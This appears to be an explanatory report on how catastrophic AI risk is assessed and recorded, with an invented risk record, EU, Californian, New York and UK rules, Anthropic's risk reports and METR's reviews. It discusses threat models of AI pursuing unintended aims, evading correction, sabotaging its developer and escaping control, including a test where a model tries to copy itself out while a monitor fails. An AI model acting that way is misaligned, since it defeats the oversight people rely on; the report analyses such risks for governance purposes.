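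That answer shows how little information a completed form can contain. It gives no date, steps or probability, so nobody will ever be able to say that it was wrong. Their other answers are better. They ticked the box for work that helps general prediction and planning, and conceded that it was unclear whether better forecasting would make AI more capable overall. They also wrote that safety researchers should stop working on the problem if forecasting proved hard to separate from general capabilities.

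A reader can test that condition. By July 2026 one model had matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. If this was mainly because models had improved in general, then forecasting skill is hard to separate from general capability, and Zou and colleagues should, by their own standard, advise against further work.

They also used the form's last question to add warnings about their own subject that the form didn't require. Forecasting tournaments work best for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, and can't show whether someone is good at estimating very rare disasters. Leaders may also put off a decision while they wait for a better forecast, even though preventing a risk early is often cheaper.

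A completed form is good evidence of what its authors believed on a certain date and which questions they had considered, but it can't show that they were right, thought of every route to harm, or answered honestly. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that no single answer settles whether research reduces existential risk. Researchers leave a box empty when the answer is no or the question doesn't apply, so an empty box doesn't show which they meant, or whether they read the question at all.

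Someone with no stake in the work can fill in a second copy of the sheet, and a reviewer can ask about any answers that differ from the authors'. Hendrycks and Mazeika did something similar when they wrote a sample sheet for another group's paper on making image classifiers harder to fool. They ticked two boxes that count against the work, one of them because the method reduces performance.

### A completed record

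This record brings together the invented example from the sections on probability and cost. The evidence, people and dates are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and time frame | How likely is it that people lose control of an AI system and at least a million people die as a result, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036? |
| Purpose and type | To decide whether to fund a $10 billion safety programme; explorative scenario with probabilities |
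| Causal steps | AI does most AI research (0.6), a system in high-stakes use pursues unintended aims (0.3), nobody corrects it in time (0.3), the harm becomes catastrophic (0.25) |
| Assumptions | Each step assumes the earlier ones; half of possible worlds are rushed, and these are worse at preventing and correcting failures. **Most influential: failed correction, 0.3** |
| Evidence and quality | Automation: company measurements, medium; other steps: expert judgement, weak |
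| Likelihood | 1.35% over the ten years |
| Confidence | Low (limited evidence, low agreement) |
| Severity | Nine in ten catastrophes kill 1 million people and one in ten kills 100 million; 147,000 expected deaths |
| Sensitivity | With failed correction at 0.02 or 0.48, the risk is 0.09% or 2.2% |
| Dissent | One of five assessors says 5%, and thinks the chain leaves out a route |
| Conflicts of interest | Two assessors used to work for AI developers; the ministry proposing the programme paid for the assessment |
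| Decision | Fund the programme, which lowers the risk to 1.25%, at about $920,000 per expected death prevented |
| Triggers | Review within 30 days if operators need more than an hour to stop a faulty AI system in high-stakes use |
| Review date | 1 July 2027 |
| Version history | 1.0: 0.9%, with steps treated as independent; 1.1: 1.35%, after a reviewer found a shared cause |

To find the most influential assumption, the assessors changed one probability at a time, using the low and high values from the section on probability. They had no range for automation, so they set its probability to 100%.

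| Step changed | Values | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.6 to 1 | 1.35% to 2.25% |
| Unintended aims | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.23% to 2.9% |
| **Failed correction** | **0.02 to 0.48** | **0.09% to 2.2%** |
| Harm becomes catastrophic | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.27% to 3.2% |

Failed correction is the entry to mark because it changes the risk by the largest factor, 24, and is the only one in the table that could reverse the decision the record is meant to support. Someone who cared only about the worst case might instead mark the last step, which can raise the risk further.

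Suppose the committee will pay at most $10 million per death prevented. The programme removes about 7% of the risk. If it removed the same share of a smaller risk, it would reach that limit when the total risk was about 0.12%. At 0.09%, it would prevent only about 730 expected deaths, at roughly $14 million each, and the committee should reject it. The lowest values for the other steps all leave the risk above 0.12%.

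The committee can use this to decide what to study next. It could run drills in which operators of payment networks or power grids try to stop a faulty AI system, and count how often they succeed in time. It doesn't need to resolve its disagreement with the assessor who estimated 5%, because a higher risk would make the same programme more worthwhile.

Scoring the record will be harder, because someone who said 1.35% and someone who said 0.01% would both expect no catastrophe by the end of 2036. The earlier steps are easier to score. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If AI comes to do most AI research, the assessment's 0.6 scores $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. The assessors would first have to define "most", since hours of work, tasks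 completed and money spent can give different answers.

### Three objections

People who have to fill in forms soon learn to do it without thinking. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, by a former intelligence analyst in The Cipher Brief, describes a related problem. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used ODNI's probability scale. The analyst blames the scale's seven bands, saying they require people to judge probabilities to within five points, and would replace them with four. Only the bands at the two ends are that narrow, and the others are 10 to 25 points wide, so the criticism is unfair. But the scale still isn't working if analysts mostly ignore it.

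The form should be shorter when less depends on the assessment. The UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010* says that the governance of analysis should be proportionate to the work and its uncertainty. For a small decision, the question, the estimate, the most influential assumption and a review date may be enough. For a large one, a reviewer can choose a few entries at random and ask the assessors what they would have done if those entries had been different. A field that has made no difference in ten assessments should be removed.

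The second objection is that numbers look more exact than they are. Nobody knows the risk in the example to three figures. The summary can give it as "about 1%, and plausibly between 0.1% and 3%", while the calculation keeps 1.35% so that others can repeat it. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer wide bands, which avoid false precision, but a small change in an estimate can then move a risk into a different band. In the example, correcting 0.9% to 1.35% moves the more common kind of catastrophe from risk level 6 to level 7, although the assessors' uncertainty is far larger than the change.

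Murphy and Matthews would replace guesses about likelihood with 64 observable factors, such as how often security incidents occur or whether a team has tested for bias. These are much easier to check than a probability. But they add the factors into a score, and a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance. The observations are more useful as evidence for individual steps in a scenario.

Finally, a full record can help someone cause the harm it describes. An honest account of the grid attack, for example, might name the control system with the weakest defences. The assessors can write two versions, one for the public and one for a few reviewers who have the expertise to check it and no stake in the result. American intelligence agencies similarly produce versions of reports that they can share more widely, called tearlines, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* include a directive on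 how to write them.

The public version should keep all fifteen fields and mark every omission, giving the reason and naming those who have seen the missing text. Attackers gain most from technical steps and detailed evidence, and very little from the probability, the dissent or the conflicts of interest. An organisation is most likely to find those last three entries embarrassing, so the reviewers, not the authors, should decide what is too dangerous to print.

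## What laws, governments and developers put on record

No law yet requires an AI developer to fill in all fifteen fields. An EU code comes closest, because it calls for both scenarios and probability estimates. American state laws require neither. Most of what outsiders know about the risks comes from documents that developers published voluntarily.

### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses such a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties.

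Companies that sign the code's safety chapter have to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios and base a risk model on them. Touzet and colleagues cite this requirement in arguing that AI needs better modelling methods. Signatories then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they don't have to use numbers, and an entry such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high" is enough.

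Signatories also set acceptance criteria in advance. They divide each of the four risks into tiers, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model stays within the tiers they have defined as acceptable. The tiers must refer to what the model can do and may also include risk estimates. A developer could therefore estimate and record a probability without using it in the decision.

By the time a signatory releases a model, it must normally send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report with its risk analysis and its reasons for releasing the model. The report must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The triggers and sensitivity fields have nearly the same purpose. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, while the public gets at most a summary.

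Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties in the AI Act bind every company that sells such models in the EU. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

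### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

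Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't prescribe an assessment method, so a developer could comply by reporting test scores against a threshold, with no scenario or probability.

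New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they removed its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act doesn't require scenarios or probabilities either.

| Document | Scenarios | Probabilities | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
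| EU code | Required for each systemic risk | Required, but words are enough | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 has a good rule on secrecy. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

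### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government assesses national emergencies in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version after they discount highly unlikely variations. In the 2023 register's pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die.

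Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and plot it on a grid. A likelihood score of 5 means a chance of more than 25% over the assessment period, and 1 means less than 0.2%. The top impact score starts at about 1,000 deaths, so the pandemic gets the same impact score as disasters hundreds of times smaller. The scores apply only to the chosen scenario. Milder versions may be much more likely, and officials leave out the worst ones on purpose.

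According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The short horizon makes sense because emergency planners need to know what to prepare for now, and estimates for later years are worse. But it can mean that preparations start too late. Suppose the whole 1.35% risk in the invented example falls evenly across the last five of its ten years. The risk would first come within a two-year horizon at the end of year three. If preparations take four years, they finish at the end of year seven, after two of the five dangerous years have passed.

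The invented risk averages about 1 in 740 a year, well above the floor of 1 in 100,000 a year. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% by 2100, is well above it, at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. But the floor takes no account of severity. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing everyone in the UK amounts to about 690 expected deaths a year, over 40% of the number who die on British roads, yet anything slightly less likely is left out of the assessment. Officials would also have to agree on a likelihood before they could compare it with the floor, and experts' estimates for AI differ by far more than a factor of ten.

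The government mostly treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse. That works for the power grid attack from the start of this report, since a nationwide power failure already has its own entry in the register and AI only makes it more likely. It doesn't work for an AI system that escapes its operators' control within a few days, because a chronic risk has no worst-case scenario or score, so nobody has to say which department would respond or what powers it would need. The government has partly made up for this with a National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of its response capabilities in 2026 but isn't specific to AI, and with its *AI Scenarios 2030*, which gives no likelihoods. A simple fix would be to add one or two sudden AI emergencies to the register and mark their likelihood as disputed.

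### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026 and plans to update the series every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic argues for an overall level of risk, which it does not do in the documents that accompany individual models. On sabotage by its own AI, for example, the company lists its claims, including that its tests had found no dangerous, coherent goals in its models.

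This resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because its writers aim to support a conclusion and don't try to list every route to harm.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings (AI pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises the company for disclosing alarming things it didn't have to, but points out that cyberattacks are not among the core threat models, so the grid attack would have no obvious place in the report.

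Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell from these labels that the rating rose, but not whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

Anthropic also admitted that an earlier assumption had been false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's February rating had relied on those filters, so the company changed it to a worse one. Writing assumptions down makes such corrections possible, although the gap had lasted eleven months by the time Anthropic closed it.

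For automated research, Anthropic kept the rating at "low". A security blogger's summary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could no longer measure further improvement. The rating then depended more on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which the company had set a threshold of a twofold speedup.

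### What the outside reviewers could say

Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

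The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and the public wording also left out the uncertainty. Suppose the central estimate was 1.95, with a 90% chance that the true value lay between about 1.3 and 3, and that errors in either direction were equally likely in percentage terms. The chance that the speed-up had already passed 2 would then be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough to justify a flat "not yet".

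In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR had been harsher about the previous edition, from February. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

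METR spent about 11 weeks on the later work, interviewing staff and seeing test scores for unreleased models. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

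Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the cause of the speed-up would show competitors how to reproduce it and so increase the danger. The argument is serious, but a company with valuable trade secrets would also want to believe it. Outsiders can't tell how much the redactions owe to safety and how much to commercial interest. To settle this, a second reviewer with no commercial interest would need to read the full text, as the AI Office can with reports under the EU code.

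Even with most of its evidence missing, the assessment was the biggest single reason that Lifland and colleagues gave for moving their forecasts earlier.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. An unredacted review can therefore rest on much less access than a heavily redacted one, so readers need to know what the reviewers saw as well as what they had to leave out.

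METR also examined several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except as noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Asking all four companies the same questions makes them easier to compare than if each had designed its own report.

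### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is organised around capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Staff test a model, and an internal group reviews the results and the proposed safeguards. The company treats a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework doesn't require it to estimate how likely such a harm is.

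Thresholds are easier to check than an overall rating of "low", provided everyone knows what they are, but companies set them at different levels. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has set its threshold at a doubling of speed, far below OpenAI's fivefold increase. If one company has crossed its threshold and another hasn't, the first isn't necessarily more dangerous.

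### How nuclear power and aviation do it

Touzet and colleagues surveyed the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. Regulators in such industries often require companies to model risks, and international bodies often write the standards. All five combine two kinds of analysis.

In deterministic analysis, a regulator specifies an accident, makes pessimistic assumptions, and asks whether the system survives, regardless of how likely the accident is. The result is a pass or a fail. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for example, might have to show that emergency cooling would still prevent core damage if a main cooling pipe broke and the most important backup failed at the same moment. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

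Probabilistic analysis covers accidents missing from that list. Nuclear engineers model thousands of accident sequences in three stages, estimating how often the core would be damaged, whether radioactive material would then escape, and how it would affect people nearby. Aviation relied mainly on fixed rules until the late 1990s. It then added safety management systems, in which companies identify and rate hazards, because following the rules had not prevented accidents caused by a mixture of human error, procedure and technology.

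Nuclear risk estimates can also be roughly compared with experience. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five reactor cores in some 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. An estimate of one in a million per year would therefore be hard to defend for reactors in general. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so an auditor can check the reasoning behind an estimate but can't test the estimate against past events.

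The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify, such as a hull test or the paperwork for a batch of steel. It doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as evidence because they can't be verified. But engineers have used them to decide what to redesign in new technology without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

### Model, audit, compare

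Touzet and colleagues propose one option for AI in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances set in advance before allowing a release. They leave the level of those tolerances to politicians. For the most severe harms, they want guarantees rather than probabilities.

Each party would do what it is best placed to do. Developers know their systems, auditors have less reason to describe those systems favorably, and elected governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Setting the risk tolerance beforehand would also make it harder for a company to decide that its existing level of risk is acceptable.

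Developers would still choose the assumptions, though, and they have the conflict of interest that Murphy and Matthews describe. A pass mark makes this worse. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% risk. The system in the invented example fails at 1.35%, but if the developer argues that the chance of failed correction is 0.22 instead of 0.30, the total drops to 0.99% and the system passes. No evidence now available could show which number is right, so the developer would have to justify its assumptions, and the auditor would need the power to reject them.

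A check before release also comes too late for some risks. Anthropic has no plans to release its internal system, Model 2, and a company can speed up its own research with a model it never releases. A regulator who acts only at release would never examine such a model. California's summaries on internal use cover some of this gap. A tolerance could also apply to internal use, but someone would have to decide when during training it starts to apply.

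Touzet and colleagues concede that developers can't yet provide the guarantees. General-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to list every possible accident, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. A regulator could still require a few fixed tests. In one, testers might assume that a model is trying to copy itself out of the company and that one monitoring system has failed, then check whether the remaining controls stop it. Passing would be useful evidence that the controls work against the escape methods the testers tried, but it would not prove that they work against others.

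Touzet and colleagues also argue that the probability of the worst harms must be zero, and call for urgent research into AI that developers can prove is safe. No engineering proof can guarantee a probability of zero, because it holds only under its assumptions. For example, a proof that a system can't send data over a network doesn't rule out an employee carrying the data out on a disk, so someone would still have to estimate how likely that is.
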